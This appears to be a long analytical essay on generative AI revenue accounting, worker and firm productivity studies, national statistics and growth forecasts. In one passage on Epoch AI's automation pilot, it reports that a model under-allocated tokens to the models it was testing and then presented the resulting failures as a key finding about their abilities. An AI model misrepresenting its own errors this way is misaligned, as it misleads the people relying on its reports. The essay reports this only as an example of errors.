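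| Treatment of sales through cloud partners | OpenAI | Anthropic | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each company's own method | $50bn | $80bn | $130bn |
| Full price paid by the customer | $70bn | $80bn | $150bn |
| Only the AI company's share | $50bn | $74bn | $124bn |

So the accounting matters a lot for deciding which company is larger, but much less for judging how fast the industry is growing.

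Adding up the revenue of companies that buy from one another produces a larger error. Suppose a programmer pays $100 a month for a coding app, whose maker pays Anthropic $60 for the model, and Anthropic pays Amazon $30 for computing power. The three companies report combined sales of $190, but the programmer paid only $100. The research publication Exponential View removes this double counting in an estimate that You and Bye cite. It puts the whole generative AI industry's revenue at about $175 billion a year in June 2026 and close to $200 billion by August.

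Investors' money can also make AI sales look larger. *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026) reports that Microsoft took in $10 billion from OpenAI in the third quarter, about 11% of Microsoft's total revenue. That equals OpenAI's entire revenue from its own customers. OpenAI's adjusted costs were about $21 billion, so its customers covered less than half of them, and the rest had to come from investors, lenders or savings. Microsoft's sales were real, but they partly reflect investors' confidence in OpenAI. The same doubt applies to Anthropic's dealings with Amazon and Google, which PitchBook (2026) describes as both its largest investors and its largest revenue counterparties. However, much of the revenue Anthropic receives through them comes from the cloud companies' own customers.

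Value added, which is revenue minus purchases from other firms, shows what a company contributes better than revenue does. In the first nine months of 2025, Anthropic had $2.5 billion in revenue and $4.4 billion in computing and infrastructure costs. In the same months a year later, it had $33.2 billion in revenue and $18.8 billion in those costs. If the costs are counted as purchases, Anthropic's value added rose from below zero to at most $14.4 billion, depending on what else it bought. National accounts would show a higher figure because they count some of a company's research as investment. Without that adjustment, OpenAI's value added is still negative unless its wages and depreciation exceed $10.9 billion a quarter.

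AI companies also collect usage fees whether or not the work succeeds. An agent that fixes a bug on its fourth try may earn its developer four times as much as one that fixes it on the first. On GitHub, coding agents increased code changes far more than releases, so token revenue may have grown much faster than the supply of finished software. Some sales also probably do harm. Anthropic estimates that customers who broke its usage policy or commercial terms accounted for 5–7% of its revenue, or around $2 billion in nine months.

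### Against the size of the economy

Industry sales of $200 billion a year are equivalent to about 0.7% of American GDP or 0.2% of world output. These percentages only give a sense of scale, because GDP counts value added rather than sales, and the industry sells to customers in many countries.

Revenue figures help explain why AI revenue can grow quickly while productivity gains remain small. Suppose American firms spend $100 billion a year on AI and gain $2 of output for every dollar. After paying for the AI, they are $100 billion better off, which is about 0.3% of GDP. For the net benefit to reach 1% of GDP, they would have to gain $4 per dollar. So at this level of spending, a small effect on national productivity doesn't show that customers are wasting their money.

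If spending tripled annually for two more years, American firms would be spending $900 billion a year, and a return of $2 per dollar would leave them better off by 3% of GDP. It would then be harder to explain why national productivity still showed no gain. Either the statistics would be missing a great deal or the spending would be returning much less than buyers had hoped.

You and Bye think it matters whether revenue is growing because models are improving or because existing models are reaching more users. Growth from wider use normally slows within a few years as the market fills up, but each large improvement in the models could create new uses and start another round of growth. They calculate that if revenue kept tripling, it would match the size of today's world economy in about six years. They don't offer this as a forecast, since growth will probably slow first. A slowdown after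 the coding boom would be consistent with either a maturing industry or a pause before the next round of growth.

### Experiments and lasting demand

Firms often try a new technology without knowing whether it will be profitable. Anthropic's customers can do this easily because many of their contracts let them reduce their use or leave with little or no notice. Four figures from Anthropic's accounts would help show whether their spending lasts.

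| Figure | Latest value | Evidence of lasting demand |
|---|---|---|
| Spending by existing customers, compared with a year earlier | About 9 times | Stays above 1 after the rapid growth ends |
| Revenue under contract but not yet earned | $13.8bn, less than one quarter's sales | Grows faster than sales |
| Share of revenue from the five largest customers | 21% in the third quarter, 25% over nine months | Keeps falling while total revenue rises |
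| Revenue per dollar of computing costs | $1.72, down from $2.08 in the previous quarter | Recovers as long-term capacity replaces short-term capacity |

The contract figure is the least encouraging so far, because it rose by 28% between June and September while quarterly revenue rose by 47%. The decline in revenue per dollar of computing is less worrying if it came mainly from the rush for extra capacity. But continued price cuts could keep that ratio low even after cheaper capacity arrives.

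The retention figure would be more useful if companies published it separately for each year's new customers. A firm that began using Claude in 2025 may have spent 2026 trying it on many kinds of tasks. If it still spends as much in 2028, after learning which tasks were worth the cost, its spending is unlikely to be an experiment. If its spending falls, lower prices could be the reason, so companies would also have to report how much customers use.

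Anthropic is offering discounts to large customers that commit to minimum purchases over several years. These deals will raise revenue under contract, partly because of the discounts. Renewals will be better evidence of AI's economic value, since by then customers will know what the first contract was worth to them.

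## What firms, workers and national statistics show

To check whether AI makes work faster or better, researchers can time people on single tasks, ask firms about their results, or look for a change in national productivity. The gains look largest in the timed tasks and smallest in the national figures.

### Timing people with and without AI

Two large early studies found clear gains. In one, Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond followed 5,172 customer-service agents as their company gradually introduced an AI assistant that suggested replies. Agents with the assistant resolved about 15% more problems per hour. (The 14% that Acemoglu used comes from an earlier version of the study.) Newer and less skilled agents gained the most, and the best ones gained very little. The gradual introduction let the researchers compare agents who had the tool with similar agents who didn't have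 it yet, though the study wasn't a randomised trial.

In the other study, Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company gave a randomly chosen group of their programmers a tool that completes lines of code. Among the 4,867 developers studied, those with the tool finished about 26% more tasks, with a wide margin of error. Soto and colleagues cite both studies as examples of experiments that consistently find gains from AI.

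In early 2025, METR found that experienced developers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they were allowed to use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. It recruited 16 developers from major open-source projects, who listed 246 tasks they needed to do anyway, most of them an hour or two long. METR then decided at random whether they could use AI on each task. The developers thought AI had saved them roughly a fifth of their time, overestimating its benefit by about 40 percentage points.

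That result is now out of date because the tools have changed so much. METR started a second experiment in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, who submitted more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimates that AI reduced the returning developers' time by 18% and the new developers' time by 4%, but both confidence intervals include zero.

The second experiment probably understates the benefit, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, though METR had also made refusing easier by cutting the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Among participants, 30–50% held back some tasks in case METR told them to do the work without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks for which AI was forbidden. For example, if AI saves 10% of the time on half of a programmer's tasks and 60% on the other half, and the programmer submits only the first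 half, the trial measures a saving of 10% when the average is 35%.

The reanalysis *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) estimates an overall speed-up of 6%, ranging from 5% to 25% depending on the task and the developer. The overall estimate rises to 20% under assumptions deliberately chosen to favour large gains among the missing people and tasks, but that is still far below the speed-ups programmers report for themselves.

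In early 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers and academics, how much AI helped them. The median respondent said it made them three times as fast. METR also asked how much more valuable their work had become, and the median answer was between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording. Speed and value can differ because people use AI for things they wouldn't otherwise have bothered to do. For example, a researcher might build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of a week, even though the project may not have needed one.

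Even the lower figures may be too high. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more questions. METR could inspect the public work of two of them and was confident that both had exaggerated. METR's staff, who know about the 2025 result, reported the smallest gains of any group. The median respondent remembered a 1.3-fold gain for March 2025, but METR was timing other developers during that period and found a slowdown.

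If programmers won't work without AI, researchers can still compare one model with another. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that randomly assigned participants to use either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. They had eight hours of active work to speed up a script for training a model. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Better models therefore still seem to give skilled people a lot more help, at least on one task with an easily measured result. The pilot didn't measure how much either model helps compared with using no AI.

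### Epoch AI's test on its own staff's work

Epoch AI has tested whether leading models could do its employees' jobs. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe the first full round, in which six models attempted 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, data-centre research and research design. Each model received about as much background as a new employee would, along with its own workspace and Google account. It had one attempt and no human help. Epoch AI marked the result against the criteria it uses for its staff.

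Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led that round in October 2026, each meeting 65% of the criteria on average. Epoch AI published results for newer models in November. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models all fell short of the employee standard. These six included the two top models on Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks, or standard tests, so a model can lead on benchmarks and still not produce usable work.

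An AI's work can score highly and still be unusable because of the mistakes in it. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a pilot experiment in which GPT-6 Astra allowed the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. GPT-6 Astra then presented those failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Fable 5.1 had plenty of examples of Epoch AI's style but drew a chart too cluttered to read. A person still has to find and fix each such mistake.

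Benchmarks tend to miss such problems because their designers favour tasks that a program can grade, and because developers sometimes train models for the tests. Epoch AI's own test is also limited, as it covers a handful of tasks at one research organisation. It also gave the models no comments or chance to revise, whereas an employee who submitted a cluttered chart would get both.

The time a flawed AI draft saves depends on what is wrong with it. An employee might need ten hours to write a report, or two hours to check an AI draft of it. If the draft then needs three hours of corrections, the employee saves five hours, but if its central experiment is wrong, the employee has to start again and loses the two hours spent checking. If half the drafts are of each kind, the average saving is 1.5 hours, or 15%. A model whose drafts needed no checking would save all ten hours.

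A small improvement in quality can produce a large jump in value when it makes AI's work good enough that people stop checking it. This has happened with one of Epoch AI's tasks, making a basic chart. Fable 5.1 could produce an acceptable one on the first try most of the time, so Epoch AI dropped the task from the test and now partly automates it. Hong and colleagues expect much more economic impact as other tasks reach the same point.

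### What executives report

*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey that put the same questions to senior executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia. It ran from November 2025 to January 2026, with help from central banks. The survey found that 69% of the firms used AI, most often to generate text. But 89% of executives said AI had had no effect on their firm's labour productivity, defined as sales per employee, over the past three years, and more than 90% said the same about employment.

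These executives expect more from the next three years:

| Expected effect of AI over three years | Average |
|---|---|
| Productivity, all four countries | +1.4% |
| Productivity, United States only | +2.25% |
| Output | +0.8% |
| Employment, according to executives | −0.7% |
| Employment, according to US employees | +0.5% |

About half of the expected productivity gain therefore comes from producing more and half from employing fewer people. The executives expect more than twice Acemoglu's ten-year gain in less than a third of the time. The two figures aren't strictly comparable because buying equipment can raise sales per employee, and Acemoglu's measure excludes that effect. The executives' figure is also a forecast, and it could prove too high.

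*AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) seems to contradict this. Executives in its survey of American firms report that AI has already raised productivity, and they expect larger gains, especially in finance and highly skilled services. Brent Meyer of the Atlanta Fed worked on both papers, and both describe adoption as wide but shallow.

The two papers' findings may differ partly because one emphasises the typical firm and the other the average, which can differ even when the underlying facts are the same. If 11% of firms gained 5% each and the rest gained nothing, about nine in ten executives would report no effect, but the average gain would be 0.55%. If the firms that gained were large and employed 30% of all workers, the average weighted by employment would be 1.5%.

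Geography probably also matters, because American executives were the most optimistic of the four groups in Yotzov and colleagues' survey. But I expect the definition of productivity matters more, because Baslandze and colleagues find that measured gains lag behind the gains executives perceive, and that the benefits come mainly through new products and higher demand instead of lower costs. If an insurer uses AI to answer customers in an hour instead of a day, its managers know the service has improved, but sales per employee stay the same until more customers sign up or existing ones pay more.

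The St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* (2026) finds that firms increasingly mention AI when they discuss productivity with investors. That may reflect real gains, but executives also have an incentive to talk up AI because investors want to hear about it.

### Anthropic as an extreme case

Shallow use could explain why most firms see so little effect. Anthropic uses AI as deeply as any company, and METR spent 11 weeks there between August and October 2026, examining performance data, staffing and computing power, and interviewing about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises the findings. Anthropic's models are improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI.

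The estimate is uncertain. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 times when METR includes other companies' models. Outsiders also can't check much of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors.

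If the central estimate is right, AI can greatly increase the output of a whole organisation, not just output on single tasks. But much of the gain on single tasks is lost before it reaches the final product. Anthropic's staff merge about eight times as much code as they did in 2021–24, while its models improve about twice as fast. Very few firms resemble Anthropic, whose employees build the tool they use and whose main product is software they can test against benchmarks.

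### From minutes saved to national output

A short formula connects the timed tasks to the national figures:

Gain in output per hour = share of hours worked with AI × extra output in those hours × share of the extra output that survives

It works like Acemoglu's task-based formula, but uses hours instead of tasks and costs. The last term covers everything that goes wrong between a faster task and a finished product, such as code waiting for review or reports that nobody needed.

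Yotzov and colleagues found that executives used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week, which is 3.75% of a 40-hour week. If everyone used it that much and produced 25% more in those hours, output per hour would rise by 0.0375 × 0.25 = 0.94%, provided none of the extra output were wasted. If half were wasted, the gain would be 0.47%.

The next table converts the results of the studies above into extra output per hour and applies each result to the whole workforce, assuming that none of the extra output is lost.

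| Evidence | Extra output per hour with AI | National gain at 1.5 hours a week | At 10 hours a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's developers, early 2025 | −16% | −0.6% | −4.0% |
| METR's new developers, late 2025 | 4% | 0.2% | 1.0% |
| Customer-service agents | 15% | 0.6% | 3.8% |
| METR's returning developers, late 2025 | 22% | 0.8% | 5.5% |
| Developers at three large companies | 26% | 1.0% | 6.5% |
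| Value reported in METR's survey, 2026 | 40–100% | 1.5–3.8% | 10–25% |

None of these samples represents the workforce, and the table treats an hour of everyone's work as equally valuable. The trials measured people who had AI available throughout their work but used it only part of the time, so applying their results only to hours of actual use understates the gain. Still, the table shows that the number of hours people spend with AI matters at least as much as which of the positive trials one believes. Going from 1.5 hours to 10 multiplies every result by almost seven.

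Some evidence suggests that only part of the extra output turns into releases or value. On GitHub, code changes rose 180% but releases rose only 30%, about a sixth as much, and Chen and Stratton traced a similar loss to code review. METR's survey respondents thought they were 200% faster but only 40–100% more valuable, which suggests that a fifth to a half of the extra speed became value. Applying a range from a sixth to a half to the 0.94% gives a national gain of roughly 0.2–0.5%. Nine in ten executives could easily fail to notice gains that small.

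### The productivity pickup since 2022

American productivity has grown faster since ChatGPT appeared. In *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?*, a Kansas City Fed bulletin, Çakır Melek and Miller (2026) add up each industry's contribution to growth in output per hour. The total has averaged about 2.5 percentage points a year since late 2022, compared with 1.2 before the pandemic.

An extra 1.3 points of growth a year adds up to about 3.9% over three years. If AI raises output by 25% in each hour it is used, and nothing is wasted, every worker in the country would have to use it more than six hours a week to produce all of that growth. The executives averaged 1.5 hours. On the assumptions of the worked example, AI accounts for at most a quarter of the pickup, and more likely between a twentieth and an eighth.

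In the Federal Reserve staff paper of November 2026, Carollo and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from the timing. They found only a small effect of AI on national productivity so far, and they think the pickup probably reflects causes that were already at work before generative AI spread. That seems right to me, at least for the early part of the period. Hardly any firm could have reorganised around ChatGPT within a few months of its release, so AI is a poor explanation for faster growth in 2023.

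The pickup is also narrow. When Çakır Melek and Miller add up industries from weakest to strongest, the total stays negative until they have included about 64% of the economy, so the whole net gain comes from the remaining 36%. Industries that use more AI tended to grow faster, but AI use explains little of the overall change.

The link between AI use and growth could be misleading. Soto and colleagues divide industries by how much of their work AI could affect. Output per worker-hour has grown faster in the most exposed group (information, finance, and professional and business services), but that group was already ahead before generative AI, and the gap hasn't clearly widened. Productive industries may be quicker to adopt new software.

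One way around this is to compare how much each industry's growth changed after AI spread, instead of comparing growth rates. Tina Highfill and Jon Samuels did this with the BEA's industry accounts, taking 2022 as the starting point. In their main model, AI was associated with higher productivity and less use of labour and other inputs. The results were less robust when they changed the assumption about when AI became widespread, though AI still seemed to save labour. They also found a shift towards younger, less educated workers. This is hard to reconcile with the evidence in Carollo and colleagues' paper that AI is already affecting people at the start of their careers, which is another reason to treat the industry results as preliminary.

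### Building data centres and using them

Some recent growth comes from investment in AI rather than its use. Soto and colleagues estimate this contribution by adding up spending on software, data centres, power facilities and computers, then subtracting imports. These items contributed meaningfully to American growth from 2025 to early 2026, but the net amount varied widely between quarters because equipment imports sometimes offset much of the investment.

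Building data centres adds to GDP growth only while spending on it is rising. A hypothetical country with a GDP of $30 trillion spends $100 billion on data centres in the first year, $300 billion in each of the next two, and $100 billion in the fourth. If half the money goes on imported chips, which don't count towards GDP, data centres add about 0.33 percentage points to growth in the second year, add nothing in the third, and subtract about 0.33 points in the fourth.

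If AI lets a country's workers produce 1% more per hour, output stays 1% higher for as long as they keep using it, even if nobody builds another data centre. A slump in data-centre construction could therefore hide the gain from using AI, and the current boom can make AI look more productive than it is.

Productivity statistics make it hard to separate the gains from using AI from the gains from buying new equipment, because both raise output per worker. Baslandze and colleagues find that most firms rent AI from suppliers and buy little equipment of their own. Cloud companies therefore record the investment, while their customers, such as banks and law firms, record any gain. This makes total factor productivity a better guide than output per hour, provided that statisticians measure the equipment correctly.

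### When the statistics could settle it

All this evidence is older than it looks. Carollo and colleagues published their paper in November 2026 but did most of the analysis in June. The executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues answered about a year ago. They were asked about the previous three years, and useful coding agents had existed for less than one of those. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue more than tripled between the start of 2026 and August. "Small so far" describes AI's effect on the economy well up to early 2026, but national figures for the rest of the year will take time to appear and longer to be revised.

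Noise causes a longer delay than publication does. Suppose productivity growth varies from year to year by about one percentage point (one standard deviation) for reasons unrelated to AI. If the earlier trend is known and each year's variation is independent, a lasting change of d percentage points takes about (2 ÷ d)² years to stand out from the noise at two standard errors.

| Yearly boost from AI | Where the figure comes from | Years before it stands out |
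|---|---|---|
| 0.07 points | Acemoglu's forecast | About 800 |
| 0.47 points | Executives in four countries | About 18 |
| 0.68 points | Aghion and Bunel's forecast | About 9 |
| 1.3 points | Electricity in Europe | 2 to 3 |

If Acemoglu is right, national statistics will never confirm it directly, because they can only fail to show a larger effect. By the same standard, the pickup since 2022 is large enough to be real, but the national total can't identify its cause. Comparisons between industries or firms can give an answer much sooner, because a recession or a change in energy prices affects both heavy and light users of AI.

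The next table gives rough dates for each view of how quickly AI capabilities become economic value. These dates are inferences from the arguments, and the people who hold the views haven't committed to the dates.

| View | By the end of 2028 | By the mid-2030s |
|---|---|---|
| AI earns trillions before it transforms the economy | Most executives report gains, and heavy users of AI pull well ahead of light users | National growth far above its old range |
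| Large effects come only just before transformation | Perhaps nothing unusual outside AI companies | Either still nothing, or a transformed economy |
| Adoption takes decades | Deeper use each year, with clear gains at a minority of firms | Gains spreading, but no broad acceleration until about 2040 |
| The total gain is small | Executives' gains fall short of the 1.4% they expected | Productivity less than 1% higher than without AI |

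The executives' forecast can be tested fairly soon, because its three years end around the close of 2028 and researchers can ask the same firms again. If about nine in ten still report no effect even though their use of AI has grown from 1.5 hours a week to ten, it will be hard to blame shallow adoption. The explanation would have to be that little of the extra output shows up in firms' results, or that firms are still making the early investments that produce the J-curve. If use is still below two hours a week, researchers will learn almost nothing about what AI could do for firms that relied on it.

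Yudkowsky expects flat national figures in 2028, so they wouldn't count against his view. Evidence for it would have to come from inside AI companies. For example, METR might find that Anthropic was improving its models ten times as fast as before while other industries changed little. If gains spread steadily from programming to accounting, logistics and manufacturing, that would count against his view.

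Even a clear acceleration in productivity growth would not show how long the faster growth would last. *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes innovations whose effect on growth fades, such as the light bulb, from those whose effect lasts, such as the dynamo. While AI was spreading, the data would look similar in either case. The difference would appear only after most firms had reorganised, when growth would either fall back to its old rate or stay high.

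## How well forecasts of AI's economic value have done

National statistics will take years to show how much AI adds to output, so anyone deciding how much to invest now has to rely on forecasts. Some of those forecasts can already be checked against what happened. They predict what AI can do, how much its developers earn, or how fast the whole economy grows, and accuracy on one of these is only weak evidence of accuracy on the others.

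### Todd's scoring of 18 months

Todd argued in March 2025 that human-level AI by 2030 was a serious possibility. In October 2026 he reviewed his own and other people's forecasts and concluded that almost everyone had underestimated AI. Superforecasters, who have a proven record of predicting world events, and the general public underestimated it most, while AI experts did better. Only the heads of AI companies were too optimistic, and Todd thinks their six-month predictions would have been fairly accurate if read as six to 18 months.

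| Quantity | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics), end of 2026 | Todd: 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (programming), end of 2026 | Todd: 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | Most forecasters: 3 hours; Todd: 6 hours | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI, end of 2025 | Most forecasters: 4% | 5.7% |
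| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters: $90bn | $100bn by July 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of the largest AI company, September 2026 | *AI 2027*: $38bn | About $65bn (Anthropic) |
| Annualised revenue of leading AI developers, end of 2026 | Todd: $225bn | Not yet known |
| Effect on GDP and employment so far | Most forecasters: small | Small |

*AI 2027* is a 2025 scenario in which AI soon automates AI research. Todd cites an estimate that events overall have moved at 70–90% of the scenario's pace. Its forecasts were therefore somewhat too fast for AI in general, and they were much too low for money.

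Todd's forecast of $225 billion may prove too high. If OpenAI and Anthropic keep growing at their third-quarter pace, they will end the year at about $180 billion combined by their usual accounting. Todd's forecast would then be a quarter above the outcome, and the superforecasters' would be half the outcome. Other developers' sales could bring the total closer to Todd's figure.

The largest misses were in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI solving something like a Millennium Prize Problem (one of seven famous problems with a million-dollar reward) was about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute runs a regular survey of specialists called LEAP, described in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025). Its median expert gave a 60%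 chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve such a problem by 2040, and a 20% chance that it would do so by 2030, the latter according to Bazir in *LEAP experts forecast 18% of work hours AI-assisted by 2030*. The 20% forecast isn't necessarily bad, since one in five events with a 20% chance should happen, but the 2054 median is harder to defend.

### Forecasts for 2025

Epoch AI's review of forecasts for the end of 2025 found a more mixed record on capability. The newsletter AI Digest had collected the forecasts about a year in advance from 421 people, many of them early in AI careers. Half of the forecasters expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030.

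The forecasters were almost exactly right about a set of machine-learning research problems and about FrontierMath, where they predicted 40% and the actual score was 40.7%. Their forecasts were 20 points too low on a cybersecurity test and 7 points too high on SWE-bench Verified. Todd's claim that almost everyone underestimated AI's abilities therefore depends on which forecasters are counted. Todd, who made his forecast later, expected a lower FrontierMath score for the end of 2026 than this group had expected for the end of 2025.

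The same enthusiasts underestimated revenue by almost half. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined $16 billion of annualised revenue, but the three companies reached $30.4 billion. About 40% of the shortfall came from an out-of-date starting figure. The survey used $4.7 billion, but OpenAI and Anthropic had already reached about $6.4 billion by the end of 2024. The median forecast implied that revenue would grow 3.4-fold, which would have given $22 billion from the correct starting figure. Revenue actually grew about 4.8-fold from that figure.

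Forecasters also overestimated public concern. Their median forecast was that 2% of Americans would name computers or technology as the country's most important problem, but about 0.6% did.

Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 forecast scores on the capability tests no better than those who expected such machines later. A year of accurate test-score forecasts is therefore a poor reason to trust someone's view of the 2030s.

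### Weaknesses in the scoring

Verdicts on AI forecasts can differ greatly depending on which questions are scored. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), from the anonymous website AI Forecast Ledger, grades what the site considers the loudest public predictions about AI. By September 2026 it had settled five and found one correct, a prediction of a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The misses included claims that AI would write 90% of code, or be smarter than any human, by the end of 2025. Loud predictions usually give dates that are too early, so a list of them will make the field look overhyped. Todd relies more on surveys, which report the median of many people's answers to the same question.

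The two scorers also treat lateness differently. If a company leader promises something in six months and it arrives in 15, the promise is a miss in the ledger but roughly right by Todd's rule of thumb. Todd's own FrontierMath forecast fails even by that generous standard. In August 2025 he expected AI to score 97% in 2030, but it reached 94% in about a year.

Several of the results in Todd's table probably have the same cause. He traces many of his misses to uncertainty in early 2025 about whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would continue. He often forecast something in between, and the faster progress continued. That mistake would tend to make forecasts of mathematics, programming, time horizons and revenue all too low, so four such misses are closer to one piece of evidence than to four.

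Eighteen months is also too short to test longer-term forecasts. A forecaster who expects rapid growth until 2028 and then a plateau will look as accurate in 2026 as one who expects growth to continue, but the two forecasts have very different implications for investors. Todd also took a side in the debate he is scoring, though he reports his own failures.

The finding about revenue is the least affected by these problems. The AI Digest respondents, the superforecasters and *AI 2027* all forecast too little revenue, despite quite different views about AI. For sales over the next year or so, it makes sense to give more weight to people who extrapolate recent growth and less to those who assume it will quickly return to normal. The record is much less useful for forecasting sales in 2035.

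### Why the growth forecasts held up

Most forecasters deserve little credit for expecting AI to have small effects on GDP by 2026, because an outcome they all predicted can't show which of them is right. Acemoglu expects small effects for a decade, Yudkowsky expects them until shortly before the end of the world, and people who compare AI to electricity expect them while firms reorganise.

AI companies' sales were also too small for a large forecasting error to matter to GDP. The 2025 survey's revenue forecast was off by $14 billion, about 0.05% of American GDP. If American firms were spending $900 billion a year on AI, a forecast of half that amount would be off by 1.5% of GDP, which would make it much harder to forecast growth correctly.

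The past 18 months are a good reason to raise forecasts of capability and revenue, but not yet to trust either the high or the low forecasts of growth. The more growth a forecaster expects from highly capable AI, the more a surprise about capability should change their growth forecast.

### Current forecasts

For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and research institutes, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. Respondents forecast American growth, then forecast it again assuming slow, moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030. On average, economists gave a 14% chance to the rapid scenario, in which AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks.

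Every group's median forecast for growth in 2025–29 was 2.4% or 2.5% a year. Eight of the nine official and private forecasts that Karger and colleagues used for comparison were between 1.9% and 2.1%, and the ninth, from the White House budget office, was 2.8%.

AI companies and people close to them often give higher numbers. *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (Moll and Imas, 2026) cites several, including those of Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who says AI could push growth to 10–15% a year, and the essayist Leopold Aschenbrenner, who writes that the coming decade could see 30% or more. Moll and Imas, both economists, consider 4–5% a more reasonable baseline for the next 10–15 years, though they don't call it a forecast. Growth of 4.7% a year would already double the economy in 15 years, and 16.6% would make it ten times as large.

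Anthropic's chief economist, Peter McCrory, gives a lower figure than the company's chief executive. He estimates that current models, as people now use them, could add 1.8 percentage points to annual labour productivity growth as the gains spread over a decade (赵 (2026), in *Anthropic首席经济学家前瞻“AI未来*). Adding that to the Congressional Budget Office's long-run growth forecast of 1.7% would give about 3.5%. The economist Gad Levanon expects growth of 3–4% through 2031 if there is no recession, according to EconoTimes' *AI Economy Roundup Spotlights 15% GDP Per Capita Bet and Growth Outlook* (2026).

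In the next table, the ranges for the surveyed groups run from the median 10th-percentile forecast to the median 90th-percentile forecast.

| Forecaster | Quantity and date | Central figure | Range | Gains from high numbers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight official and private forecasts | US growth, 2025–29 | About 2% | 1.9–2.1% | Mostly not |
| White House budget office | US growth, 2025–29 | 2.8% | – | Yes, politically |
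| Economists | US growth, 2025–29 | 2.5% | 1.0–4.0% | Little |
| Economists, rapid scenario | US growth, 2025–29 | 3.3% | 1.2–5.5% | Little |
| Superforecasters, rapid scenario | US growth, 2025–29 | 3.7% | 2.0–6.0% | Little |
| AI experts, rapid scenario | US growth, 2025–29 | 3.7% | 90th percentile: 6.5% | Some work for AI companies |
| OECD researchers | AI's addition to yearly productivity growth over ten years | – | 0.4–1.3 points | Little |
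| McCrory | The same, for the US | 1.8 points | – | Yes |
| Levanon | US growth through 2031 | – | 3–4% | Not known |
| Moll and Imas | Growth over the next 10–15 years | – | 4–5% | Moll gains from lower growth through a bet |
| Amodei | Growth with powerful AI, no firm date | – | 10–15% | Yes |

Karger and colleagues asked economists and AI experts about growth in 2025–29 and 2045–49, but not in the years between. They join the two periods with a straight line, which puts growth in 2035 under the rapid scenario at about 3.4% in the economists' forecasts and 4.3% in the AI experts'.

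Korinek and colleagues' scenarios aren't forecasts, so they don't belong in the table. The modest scenario adds less than half a percentage point to American growth by 2030, while growth in the extreme one reaches 15% a year, as Mathrubhumi reports. Unemployment in the extreme scenario is nearly 12% (Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026)). Fortune's *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026) notes that the model calculates output without accounting for whether people can afford to buy it, which makes 15% growth alongside mass unemployment look easier than it probably would be.

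High forecasts help AI companies raise money, but they may also reflect what people in those companies see at work. Elon Musk, whose own companies depend on enthusiasm for AI, guessed on 18 September 2026 that American growth would roughly double to 4% in 2027 (24/7 Wall St.'s *Elon Musk predicts AI will push US GDP growth to 4%* (2026)). Twelve days later he guessed that it would be above 3.3% (24/7 Wall St.'s *Elon Musk calls for GDP growth above 3.3% next year* (2026)). Both forecasts are for 2027, so they can be tested soon.

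Surveys have a different problem, because respondents face few consequences for being wrong. Karger and colleagues paid respondents by the hour and gave prizes for good explanations, not for accuracy. They also displayed past growth prominently, and acknowledge that this may have pulled forecasts towards past growth.

Moll and the economist Robin Hanson have bet the philosopher Will MacAskill and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that American GDP per person won't rise by 15% or more in a single year by the end of 2033. Growth is measured from the previous peak, so a rebound from a recession won't count. Moll pays $80,000 if it happens and receives $20,000 if it doesn't, so the bet is fair if the probability is 20%. MacAskill and Patel presumably think the chance is higher than that, since they would win in a boom, when money would probably be worth less to them.

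### Disagreement about AI or about the economy

Karger and colleagues used the three scenarios to find out why economists' forecasts differ. Disagreement about how capable AI will be accounted for 0.3% of the total variance in forecasts of growth for 2030, and disagreement about growth at a given level of capability accounted for 16%. Nearly all the rest came from each economist's own uncertainty.

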